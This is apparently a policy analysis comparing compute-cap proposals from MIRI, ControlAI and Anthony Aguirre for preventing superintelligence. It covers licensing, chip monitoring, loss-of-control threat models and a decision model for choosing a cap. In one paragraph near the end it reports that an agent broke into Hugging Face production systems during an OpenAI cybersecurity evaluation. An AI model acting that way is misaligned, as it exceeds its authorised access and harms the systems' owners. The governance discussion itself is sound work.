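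On algorithms, Miotti answers that the plan never relied on compute alone. Its licensing rules include a capability test, in which regulators give an AI the same tasks as human remote workers. If the AI does better, the law treats it as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its training used. The test would also catch models that gain their ability by using a lot of inference compute, as o1 did. Miotti prefers it to exam-style benchmarks because it compares AI with people doing real work. He admits that the first versions would be imperfect and wants governments to start developing them.

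The test is a sensible backstop, but it can only measure a model that already exists, which may be too late. It also means that the plan starts to restrict AI well short of superintelligence, since a system that outperforms typical remote workers need not be better than the best humans at anything. It is hard to see how AI could automate most labour without outperforming remote workers, unless many narrow systems shared the work. Much of the automation that Miotti promises would therefore come from systems that his test flags.

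ControlAI's 20-year aim makes algorithmic progress a bigger problem than it would be for a short pause. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year for 20 years, a given capability would need about 3.5 billion times less compute. To offset that, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to around 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than a second. Progress may well slow long before then, particularly if AIs can't help with the research. But Miotti wants to leave human researchers free to improve AI, so the plan lacks the direct limits on research that MIRI's draft uses to protect its cap.

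### The 2023 draft treaty

A year earlier, in November 2023, Miotti had drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds while working at the AI company Conjecture (Miotti, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). Above the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, which might include outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. States would ban all AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that MIRI's researchers later chose for their cap.

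Bilge, the plan's second author, had proposed his own limits in a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and Miotti's draft borrows some of that treaty's principles. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's treaty would have allowed only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would have banned developing any model above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares the limits in both treaties with the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4.

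| Limit | FLOP | GPT-4's compute as a multiple of the limit | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti: safety rules begin | 10^21 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Bilge: international laboratory only | 10^23 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Miotti: ban | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| Bilge: ban for everyone | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.8 | 20 |

Bilge's highest limit was just above GPT-4, so it would have held the frontier roughly where it was. Miotti's ban applied well below the frontier from the start. His lower threshold would have covered some ordinary university research, since one H100 running at 40 percent of full speed performs 10^21 operations in about a month. Other proposals from the period fall within the same range. Scholefield and colleagues list a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for a proposal by Robert Trager and co-authors and 10^25 for one by the campaign group PauseAI. They also note that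 proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do.

Miotti's ban was also stricter than the one in MIRI's draft, which lets people keep the models they have. Miotti's ban covered the deployment, possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as their development, and the articles on thresholds make no exception for existing models. Read literally, the treaty would have required states to withdraw GPT-4, which millions of people were using by then.

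The text also had a loophole. It defined a floating-point operation as a 32-bit operation, but developers usually train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could have argued that most of a run didn't count.

Miotti expected the thresholds to come down. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, because better algorithms and new prompting techniques would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. The moratorium could end only if a new international agency found compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, whatever its training compute. Some people would say the best models of 2026 already meet the treaty's definition of human-level AI, which requires only human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.

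*Taking control* (2023), an earlier policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, helps explain how such low limits could seem narrow. It attributes the risk of extinction to "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. It argues that most AI research with practical uses, such as cancer detection and trading algorithms, has nothing to do with scaling. On that view, a cap affects a few companies and leaves useful AI alone. The argument was reasonable for specialised systems like those, but it is weaker now that so many applications run on large general models, because a cap on a general model also limits whatever people build with it.

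### Who may go further

Both Miotti's early policy work and *A Narrow Path* would let an international body go beyond the limit set for others. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil wanted a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* proposes a similar body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). It would do more advanced research than private companies may, under the kind of security that protects military secrets. Member countries would share the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe. Miotti presents this as a reason for countries to join, and as an outlet for ambitions that might otherwise lead to a race.

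The exemption is in tension with the case for a cap. If nobody knows how to control a system above a certain level, neither does an international laboratory. Miotti would reply that GUARD is meant to build powerful tools, not a superintelligence. But to do that safely, its staff would have to know where superintelligence begins, and the plan leaves the science that might establish this to Phase 2, after GUARD has started work. The 2023 treaty was more consistent. Its agency would study powerful systems, but the text gives it no right to exceed the moratorium while it lasts.

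### Enforcement in China

*A Narrow Path* proposes that national regulators, adequately independent of political decision-making, enforce the Phase 0 rules. The regulators could halt training runs, permanently revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in the worst cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Critics doubt that a Chinese regulator could use such powers against a company that the Communist Party or a provincial government wanted to succeed.

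During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province proud of its local AI company could shield it in the same way, even if China's leaders sincerely want to comply.

A regulator may not need to be independent if outsiders can check its work. China's nuclear agencies sit inside Party-led ministries, yet they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and China's civil nuclear regulation is by most accounts a success. ControlAI's plan already includes a similar international body, and Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that countries should also monitor each other. But the plan sets up national regulators in Phase 0 and the international system only in Phase 1, so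 it would depend most on domestic enforcement when no outsiders were checking that enforcement. Moving inspections into Phase 0 would help, but it wouldn't remove the longer-term risk that China will have less to lose by leaving once it can make enough advanced chips of its own.

### The campaign since 2024

In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government, ControlAI still called *A Narrow Path* its comprehensive policy proposal. But its campaign describes what it wants mostly in terms of intentions and capabilities. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI asks governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to prohibit dangerous capabilities and "precursors" such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to demonstrate that it won't use forbidden capabilities, and there would be a licensing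 system for advanced AI.

The first demand would apply only to developers who mean to build a superintelligence, not to anyone who might build one by accident. The demand about precursors covers accidents better, and it carries over the most disputed condition of *A Narrow Path*, the ban on AIs improving AIs. The campaign therefore asks for much more than a ban on superintelligence, even before anyone sets a compute level. The licensing system could reintroduce a compute level, because a law that requires a licence before training has to identify the models it covers before they exist.

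ControlAI says that it has won public support from high-ranking politicians and has written draft bills for Britain and the United States, and it has also prepared briefs for lawmakers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for Britain, describes the problem as AI capable of surpassing human intelligence "across many domains". That is a lower threshold than being substantially better than humans at everything, so a regulator with that remit would have to act well before superintelligence.

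## What do tool-AI proposals allow, and where do they put the limit?

MIRI's draft and ControlAI's plan mostly list what developers may not do. Anthony Aguirre also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but much of his March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, describes the AI that companies should build instead. He calls it tool AI, meaning AI that people use and control rather than AI that competes with or replaces them. The essay, which reworks his earlier *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

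Aguirre's cap is higher even though he wants to prohibit, if anything, more. He would prohibit both "full AGI" and superintelligence, which he defines as anything beyond full AGI. He uses "full AGI" to mean an AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new ones. No human meets that definition, so it is a much higher bar than the usual one for AGI. AI at the level of an ordinary professional, or even of an expert in most fields, would stay legal but regulated.

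Aguirre also argues that as long as companies and countries compete, they will hand more and more decisions to their AGIs, and humans will lose control even if every AGI obeys its owner.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the worst dangers come from AI that is strong in all three. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define what counts as strong in each. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it does a wide range of work, including work it wasn't trained for, as GPT-4 does. It has strong intelligence if it performs like a human expert, which a narrow system must do at its best tasks and a general system must do across a broad range. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this definition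 of strong intelligence, but GPT-4 doesn't.

An AI that lacks one of the three can still be very useful. A personal assistant might be general and autonomous without being especially clever, and an "oracle" might know a great deal about everything but only answer questions. Aguirre wants companies to build both, as well as narrow systems, which a cap on training compute barely affects. By his figure, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below even the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

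The scheme is less reliable for general models. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be bad at planning or to avoid questions about how to act. But o3 already had two of the properties in early 2025, and companies have since turned models like it into agents that work through long tasks. The best models of 2026 plausibly have all three, in which case some products already on sale would count as AGI rather than tools.

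When a single tool isn't enough, Aguirre would connect several. One component might be general and another a superhuman specialist, and they would exchange messages in language people can read, so that an auditor could see which part did what. He grants that such a system may take more work to build than one enormous network, and the 2023 essay adds that it may also be less powerful. But the cap would forbid training the enormous network, so the modular system would no longer have to compete with it.

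Where a tool acts by itself, Aguirre wants its maker to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. A mathematical proof, for instance that people can always shut the system down, would be better. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, but he calls extending this to AI itself very ambitious.

Aguirre thinks people would get almost everything they want from AI under his limits. Curing all diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback, but he argues that humanity could still build AGI later, once it was safe, and that almost everyone would benefit. That is true for a delay of a few years, but Aguirre would keep the limits in place indefinitely, and many people who are now old or ill would die before they could benefit if the delay lasted decades.

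### What the two limits count

In the chapter "How to not build AGI" of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to set two hard limits. Under his proposed starting values, no more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any AI output, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

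The first limit counts more than an ordinary training total does. It includes every computation that could have changed the output, such as preparing the data and training any other AI that produced some of it. Suppose a company trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which is called distillation. If the large model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 3 × 10^26, the small model counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and is illegal, although neither run exceeded the cap. MIRI's draft seems to leave the production of synthetic data out of the total. Aguirre's count stops where a human has significantly changed the input, and it excludes trial models that people looked at and discarded. Auditors would probably have trouble with both exceptions.

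The second limit covers how people use a finished model, which a training cap does not restrict. They can let it reason for an hour instead of a second, or run ten thousand copies of it on one problem. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that competent people solve in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To match human speed, o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP per second, which is the proposed limit.

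Reaching 10^20 operations a second would take about 101,000 H100-equivalents running at their full speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second each, or roughly 250,000 at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of some 700,000 H100s, so it could run nearly three such systems at once.

The limit leaves a lot of room for models that don't reason at such length. The original GPT-4 needed about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, and Aguirre estimates that seven tokens per second matches the speed of human thought, so one copy of GPT-4 running at that speed uses about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The limit would allow a single system to run 25,000 such copies at once, and even more copies of newer models, which need less compute per token.

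Keep the Future Human does not make entirely clear what counts as a single system. Under its formal definition, copies that share their results count together, because each can change what the others produce, while two customers' unrelated conversations count separately. But it also offers a shortcut of using the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model. By that measure, a popular chatbot could exceed the limit just because it has many users.

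FLOP per second is also a rough measure of inference. Chips generating text often wait for data from memory, so clusters with the same nominal speed can do very different amounts of work. Jason Li's November 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, therefore compares chips by memory and links to other chips as well as speed.

The two limits may interact in a way that Aguirre perhaps didn't intend. A system running at 10^20 FLOP per second performs 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. If all the computation that goes into an output counts toward the 10^27 FLOP limit, an agent that ran at full speed and built on its own earlier results would reach the limit by then, however little compute its training took. Elsewhere the appendixes describe 10^27 FLOP as the limit for training, and on that reading the agent could keep running.

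### From an American pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example of a "gate closure", the US government cites national security and asks companies not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. A request that covered chips designed in America would reach further, because TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes the vast majority of AI chips. The government also urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't. In March 2025 companies could have agreed to this without giving anything up immediately, since nobody had yet trained a model that large.

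Within about a year, American rules would require developers to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would have to build controls into their products, so that any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about a thousand H100s, would stop unless it regularly received permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The controls could also block connections to chips that were not on an approved list. Timing a chip's signed reply could show roughly where it was, because the reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick one must come from nearby. Keep the Future Human says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls.

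The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would adopt rules at least as strict as the American ones and restrict non-members' purchases of high-end chips. At the last stage, the chips would send their reports directly to the agency, and any limits it had agreed with its members would become law.

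This sequence sensibly puts the means of enforcing the cap in place before the cap binds anyone internationally. Until then, much depends on whether companies honour a request. The monitoring would be much less intrusive than MIRI's, since it begins at about a thousand H100s rather than sixteen. Aguirre still expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and admits that within a country the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation".

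### Liability and licences below the cap

Aguirre doesn't expect his cap to prevent AGI. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool that, unless it is "quite low", probably won't stop an AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm. He sets a high cap and leaves everything below it to courts and regulators. MIRI's researchers responded to similar doubts by proposing a low cap.

Aguirre would start with the courts because regulation takes time; the EU AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Developers of an AI that is strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for the harm it does even if they were careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full damages from any of the companies involved. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.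 He hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control, or that it used little compute. The compute threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP. The compute exemption assumes that a model trained with little compute is weak, which is no longer safe to assume. If regulators had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier of capability, just by giving a credible estimate of their compute. Aguirre's broad way of counting compute might put some of those models over the threshold, and regulators could choose a lower one.

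Licensing would follow, in five tiers.

| Tier | Which AI | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
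| RT-4 | Above either compute limit | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk stays below an authorised level. In principle, then, a developer could get a licence for a full AGI, but nobody knows how to give the guarantees that RT-3 demands, so the tier would work as a ban until the science improved, much like ControlAI's condition on unbounded AI. If the best models of 2026 are strong in all three properties, the tier would keep them off the market too. Aguirre's plan has by far the loosest compute cap of the three, but a strict regulator could use the tiers to restrict today's leading products without invoking the cap.

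### How the limits changed between 2023 and 2025

The 2023 essay put the limit close to GPT-4. Aguirre suggested that about 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. An early 2024 version of *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* still has the placeholders N and M for the training and inference limits. A later revision, still dated 2023 on its title page but citing papers from 2024, gives 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for inference. In March 2025 Aguirre raised the training limit tenfold and the inference limit ten-thousandfold.

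The inference limit rose from the equivalent of about ten H100 chips to about 100,000. Under the old limit, GPT-4 could have produced about 18 tokens a second, two or three times the pace of human thought. That fit Aguirre's reason for limiting speed, which was that people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. Under the new limit, it could produce about 180,000, which is too fast for anyone to follow. The limit was probably raised because of the arrival of reasoning models. At the old limit of 10^16 FLOP per second, o3 would have needed between 28 hours and 12 days to solve a single ARC-AGI puzzle.

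The training limit rose from 10^26 to 10^27 as the largest models grew. The old limit was about five times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 exceeded it in February 2025, so it was already out of date when the new essay appeared. Aguirre remarks that 10^27 was again more than any existing model had used, though the gap was less than tenfold.

In 2023, Aguirre argued that humanity should stop at the then-current level of AI because nobody knows how far AI can go before the loss of control becomes unstoppable, and because stopping only gets harder. Sixteen months later, the same reasoning supported a limit ten times higher, which weakens the case for any particular number. He could fairly reply that the 2025 plan depends less on the number because liability and licensing cover the models below it.

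### Where 10^27 FLOP lies now

The largest reported training run is now very close to the cap. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, repeats New York Times figures that OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations to train GPT-1 and nearly an octillion (10^27), 50 million times as many, to train GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying 1.8 × 10^19 by 50 million gives 9 × 10^26, which is more than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 and about 10 percent below Aguirre's limit. Estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by more than 10 percent, and Aguirre's method of counting might add the compute spent on generating data. A regulator who applied the cap today might therefore well find that GPT-6 Astra exceeds it.

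Hardware has been sufficient to reach the 10^27 FLOP cap for some time. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. At about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month, the site could reach the cap in a little over two months. Lee expects a second Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the cap in under a week.

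Aguirre's cap would forbid Anthropic's next large model if Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for its training compute is right. The cap restricted nobody in March 2025, but it now limits the next generation of the largest models, solely because training runs have grown.

### The three plans compared

Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. In the table, "frontier" means the largest reported training run: GPT-4 in November 2023, Grok 3 in March 2025, Grok 4 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra now. ControlAI's compute figures come from the treaty Andrea Miotti drafted in 2023, before *A Narrow Path*.

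| | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | ControlAI | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence | Prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years | Prevent full AGI and superintelligence |
| Training cap | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (2023 treaty) | 10^27 FLOP, with a separate limit on inference |
| Cap relative to the frontier at publication | 1/500 | 1/20 | Less than 10 times |
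| Cap relative to the frontier in late 2026 | About 1/900 | About 1/900 | About 1.1 times |
| Duration | Open-ended; the technical body can revise the cap | At least 20 years | Indefinite, until an international agreement lifts the cap |
| Research | Bans or monitors work that would significantly advance general AI or cut the compute it needs | Humans may improve AI; AIs may not improve other AIs | No general limits, but no building of self-replicating or autonomously self-improving systems |
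| Existing models | People may keep using them, with post-training up to 10^23 FLOP | The 2023 treaty withdraws those above the cap; *A Narrow Path* makes developers remove or contain forbidden abilities | All were below the cap in March 2025; liability and licensing depend on their properties |

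## Does uncertainty about the danger point justify a low cap?

Anthony Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, yet neither he nor MIRI's researchers claim to know how much compute it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous AI. The authors of earlier treaties, who didn't know either, drew their lines anywhere from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's researchers nevertheless treat this ignorance as their main reason for choosing a low number. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

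1. At some level of training compute, the danger point, developers would create an AI that causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows where that point is.
2. Once developers have crossed the danger point, nobody can undo the result.
3. Stopping too early costs much less than stopping too late.
4. So governments should set the cap well below their best guess of the danger point.

MIRI's driver in fog is in the same position, since he can't recover from going over the cliff and braking costs him only time.

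The argument assumes that a danger point exists, which has some theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that pursue a goal defined by outcomes, and gives conditions under which almost any such goal leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Specifying a safe goal would require a prohibitive amount of information. The paper also gives conditions under which limiting the agent's capabilities prevents the catastrophe and still lets it produce something valuable, which is what proponents of caps hope for. The result may not carry over to today's AI, because developers usually freeze a model's parameters after training, and a frozen model doesn't explicitly optimise a goal while people use it. The paper does not establish when frozen systems are safe.

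The claim that harm would be irreversible is easiest to defend for superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, treats loss of control as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence and human extinction as the likely result. A weaker model that helped criminals break into computers could do great damage, but people could recover and tighten the rules afterwards.

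Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and America's technological lead, impose losses on industry and investors, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and because societies impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the 10 percent covers all future advances in AI. To choose between a cap of 10^24 and one of 10^26, governments would need to know how much of that risk comes from training runs between the two, and no one has surveyed experts on that question.

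### The choice of a cap as a decision problem

A higher cap allows more useful AI but makes it more likely that somebody crosses the danger point. The best cap is the one at which the benefit of slightly more compute equals the added probability of catastrophe times its cost. If x is the cap in powers of ten, so that x = 24 means 10^24 FLOP, the condition is

b(x) = h(x) × L

- b(x) is the benefit of raising the cap slightly from 10^x, expressed per tenfold increase in compute.
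- h(x) is the hazard, which is the probability, again per tenfold increase, that the danger point lies just above 10^x, given that it does not lie below.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe, measured in the same units as the benefit.

The hazard comes from people's beliefs about the danger point. If F(x) is the probability that the danger point lies below 10^x, and f(x) is the rate at which that probability rises with x, then the hazard is h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)). If the benefit of more compute shrinks and the hazard grows as the cap rises, there is a single best cap, and governments gain by moving toward it from either direction.

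In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) derive a condition of this form for any quantity that sets off a catastrophe at some unknown level, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. The condition holds when the catastrophe immediately follows the crossing of that level. Applying it to a compute cap also requires assuming that somebody will train a model right up to the cap, and that the loss is the same however far they go past the danger point.

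### An illustrative example

Suppose governments' best guess for the danger point is 10^28 FLOP, and their beliefs about the exponent follow a normal distribution with a median of 28 and a standard deviation of 2. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them. Governments would then see about a 2 percent chance that the danger point is below 10^24 FLOP, a 16 percent chance that it is below 10^26, and a 31 percent chance that it is below 10^27.

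The hazard per tenfold increase in compute is about 3 percent at 10^24, 14 percent at 10^26 and 25 percent at 10^27. A cap of 10^24 is therefore the best choice if another tenfold increase is worth about 3 percent of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and 10^26 is best if it is worth 14 percent. Both caps are far below the best guess of 10^28, so MIRI's premises do lead to its conclusion. The best cap falls as the uncertainty widens and the potential loss grows.

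Real governments would have little idea what numbers to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes estimates of AI risk as still too unreliable to base decisions on. The same weakness affects a treaty proposal by Cass-Beggs and others, described by Scholefield and colleagues, which would prohibit AI above a level of "unacceptable risk" but gives no compute figure. Such a rule would target the risk itself, but an inspector couldn't apply it before training.

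### The runs that have already happened

The example so far leaves out the very large models that developers have already trained. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, has been in use since July 2025 without causing a catastrophe. One commenter on MIRI's proposal argued that governments should therefore allow runs that use less effective compute than the existing ones, and suggested that owners could keep about 64 H100 chips unmonitored instead of 16. Even with algorithms ten times better, 64 chips would need about 50 years to match the largest run. MIRI replied that the two sides disagreed about chips largely because they started from different limits, 10^24 FLOP for MIRI and 5 × 10^26 for the commenter.

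In the example, the danger point had about a 26 percent chance of lying below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a run of that size proves harmless, governments can rule out that range and scale the remaining 74 percent up to 100 percent. The chance that the danger point lies between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP then rises from about 5 percent to about 7 percent (5 out of 74). The largest run may now exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because the figures Parekh repeats imply about 9 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the probability that the danger point lies below each cap, with algorithms held fixed.

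| Cap (FLOP) | Before any large run | After a harmless run of 5 × 10^26 | After a harmless run of 9 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^26 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^27 | 31% | 7% | 1% |
| 10^28 | 50% | 33% | 29% |

With fixed algorithms, then, a cap of 10^24 is no safer than one at 5 × 10^26, and it gives up more of AI's benefits. The estimated risk at 10^24 drops to zero whatever beliefs governments start from, but the percentages for higher caps depend heavily on the invented numbers. Going from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 would carry a risk of about 2 percent if the median were 10^30, and about 19 percent if it were 10^27 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

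Liski and Salanié prove the general result. If crossing the danger point would cause a catastrophe immediately, and society has already gone further than it would have chosen to at the outset, the best policy is usually to stay put, because going further is too dangerous and going back gains nothing. The driver in fog should likewise stop and stay where he is. His car stops as soon as he brakes, and he knows there is no cliff on the road he has just driven, so reversing for several miles wouldn't make him any safer.

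Not knowing how far above the frontier the danger lies is a good reason not to go above the frontier. MIRI's researchers give this uncertainty as their reason for keeping AI below the frontier, but that conclusion needs a different reason.

The same arithmetic supports a cap at the frontier quite strongly. Just above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the hazard in the example is about 22 percent per tenfold increase in compute. Raising the cap would be worthwhile only if ten times more compute were worth over a fifth of the loss from crossing the danger point, and hardly anyone would say that if the loss is human extinction. Raising it in small steps reduces the risk only if something warns developers in time to stop. Otherwise, the chance of crossing the danger point between 5 × 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP is 33 percent whether they get there in one run or in ten.

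### Dangers that appear late

The objection from past runs assumes that if one of those runs had been catastrophic, everyone would know by now. Liski and Salanié drop this assumption. They give the example of a skater on thin ice who doesn't hear the first crack form and may have time to turn back before the ice gives way. In their model, society may already have triggered a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. They call the probability of this the legacy of the past, and it falls with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

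Seventeen months have passed since Grok 4's release. For simplicity, suppose that the whole 26 percent risk in the example dates from that month. If a catastrophe takes a year on average to appear, the chance that one is already under way is now about 8 percent. If it takes five years on average, the chance is still 21 percent, and only after another ten quiet years would it fall to about 3 percent. (These figures are slightly too high, since smaller models have had longer to show their dangers.)

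*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which crossing an unknown tipping point permanently raises the risk of an environmental catastrophe. In the model, survival is evidence that the tipping point hasn't been crossed. That evidence is much stronger after a long period at a steady level than after a sharp recent increase, when survival conveys almost no information. AI is closer to the second case, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year, and models above 10^26 FLOP have existed for less than two years.

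A danger could appear late because people haven't yet found out what a model can do. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, describes a test of the model GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks. Its score rose from 52.5 to 65.5 percent when testers changed its tools, the information they gave it and the feedback it received, but not the model itself. Its score on security tasks also varied widely with the software around it. The summary also mentions that an agent broke into the production systems of the company Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. None of this is a catastrophe, but it shows that a model's first months in use don't reveal everything it can do.

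The danger might also have no fixed threshold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It includes a "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which builds up with each gain in capability, and it allows for danger that builds up each month. At 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe over a year is about 11 percent. Even at that rate, there would be an 84 percent chance of no catastrophe in the 17 months since Grok 4, so the fact that none has happened is only weak evidence against a danger of that size.

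Late or continuing dangers can justify going back below the frontier, but only if going back reduces the harm. Liski and Salanié find that a planner who can do little to reduce the harm from a coming catastrophe should go further when the legacy is large, to enjoy the benefits while they last. This result is awkward for anyone who argues that AI developers may already have crossed the danger point. If going back does reduce the harm, the planner should go back at first and then, as the fear fades, return to the highest level reached before. In their pandemic example, this means a complete lockdown followed by a gradual reopening.

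A cap would correspond to that retreat if it reduced the danger from models already in use. MIRI's cap mostly doesn't, because people could go on running those models. It would stop developers, perhaps more careless ones, from training new models of the same strength, which would reduce a danger that grows with the number of training runs. The value of this depends on how many strong models are already in circulation. If the fear is that past training runs will cause a delayed catastrophe, the case for staying below the frontier should also weaken over time. A government that relied on this argument would need to say how many years without a catastrophe would be enough.

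### Better algorithms and automated research

In the fog analogy, better algorithms bring the cliff closer to the car. The largest past run shows only that its amount of compute was safe with the methods used at the time. If methods later became nine times more efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as the 9 × 10^26 FLOP run, and any larger run would exceed the capability already shown to be safe. So a cap that has to stay safe for several years must start below the frontier.

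This is a sound reason for a lower cap, and MIRI's researchers give it themselves. But algorithmic progress also gives us experience with more capable AI at lower compute. Anthropic's 2026 models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are stronger than Grok 4 and used less compute, so their harmless use so far is evidence about more capable AI. The cap therefore needs to allow only for improvements made after the latest harmless models, not for all progress since 2025.

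Past training runs are weaker evidence against the fear that AI will automate AI research before it becomes superintelligent. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median predictions for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Crossing this kind of danger point would speed up research, as is already happening at companies whose models write code and run experiments, but it wouldn't look like a catastrophe. The disaster might follow several models later, so a year without one is weak evidence that developers haven't crossed the danger point.

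Still, this uncertainty is mainly a reason to stop soon. Scher and colleagues use it to explain why governments shouldn't wait and pause later. They add that waiting lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. These are all reasons not to let the frontier advance further, but they don't imply that a new run of 10^25 FLOP would be more dangerous than the larger runs before it, unless the new run uses better methods or adds to the number of unmonitored AI researchers.

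### How much of the gap ignorance can justify

MIRI's cap is about 900 times lower than the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Not knowing where the danger point is justifies, by itself, stopping at the frontier or a little below it to allow for errors in the estimates, but it justifies essentially none of that 900-fold gap.

Expected progress in algorithms before a treaty takes effect accounts for part of it. Two years at threefold a year would lower the cap ninefold, to about 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators might also want to leave room for another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. That would be a further factor of 7.2 and would take the cap to about 1.4 × 10^25. (Breakthroughs of this kind may already be part of the average trend, in which case the second adjustment counts them twice.)

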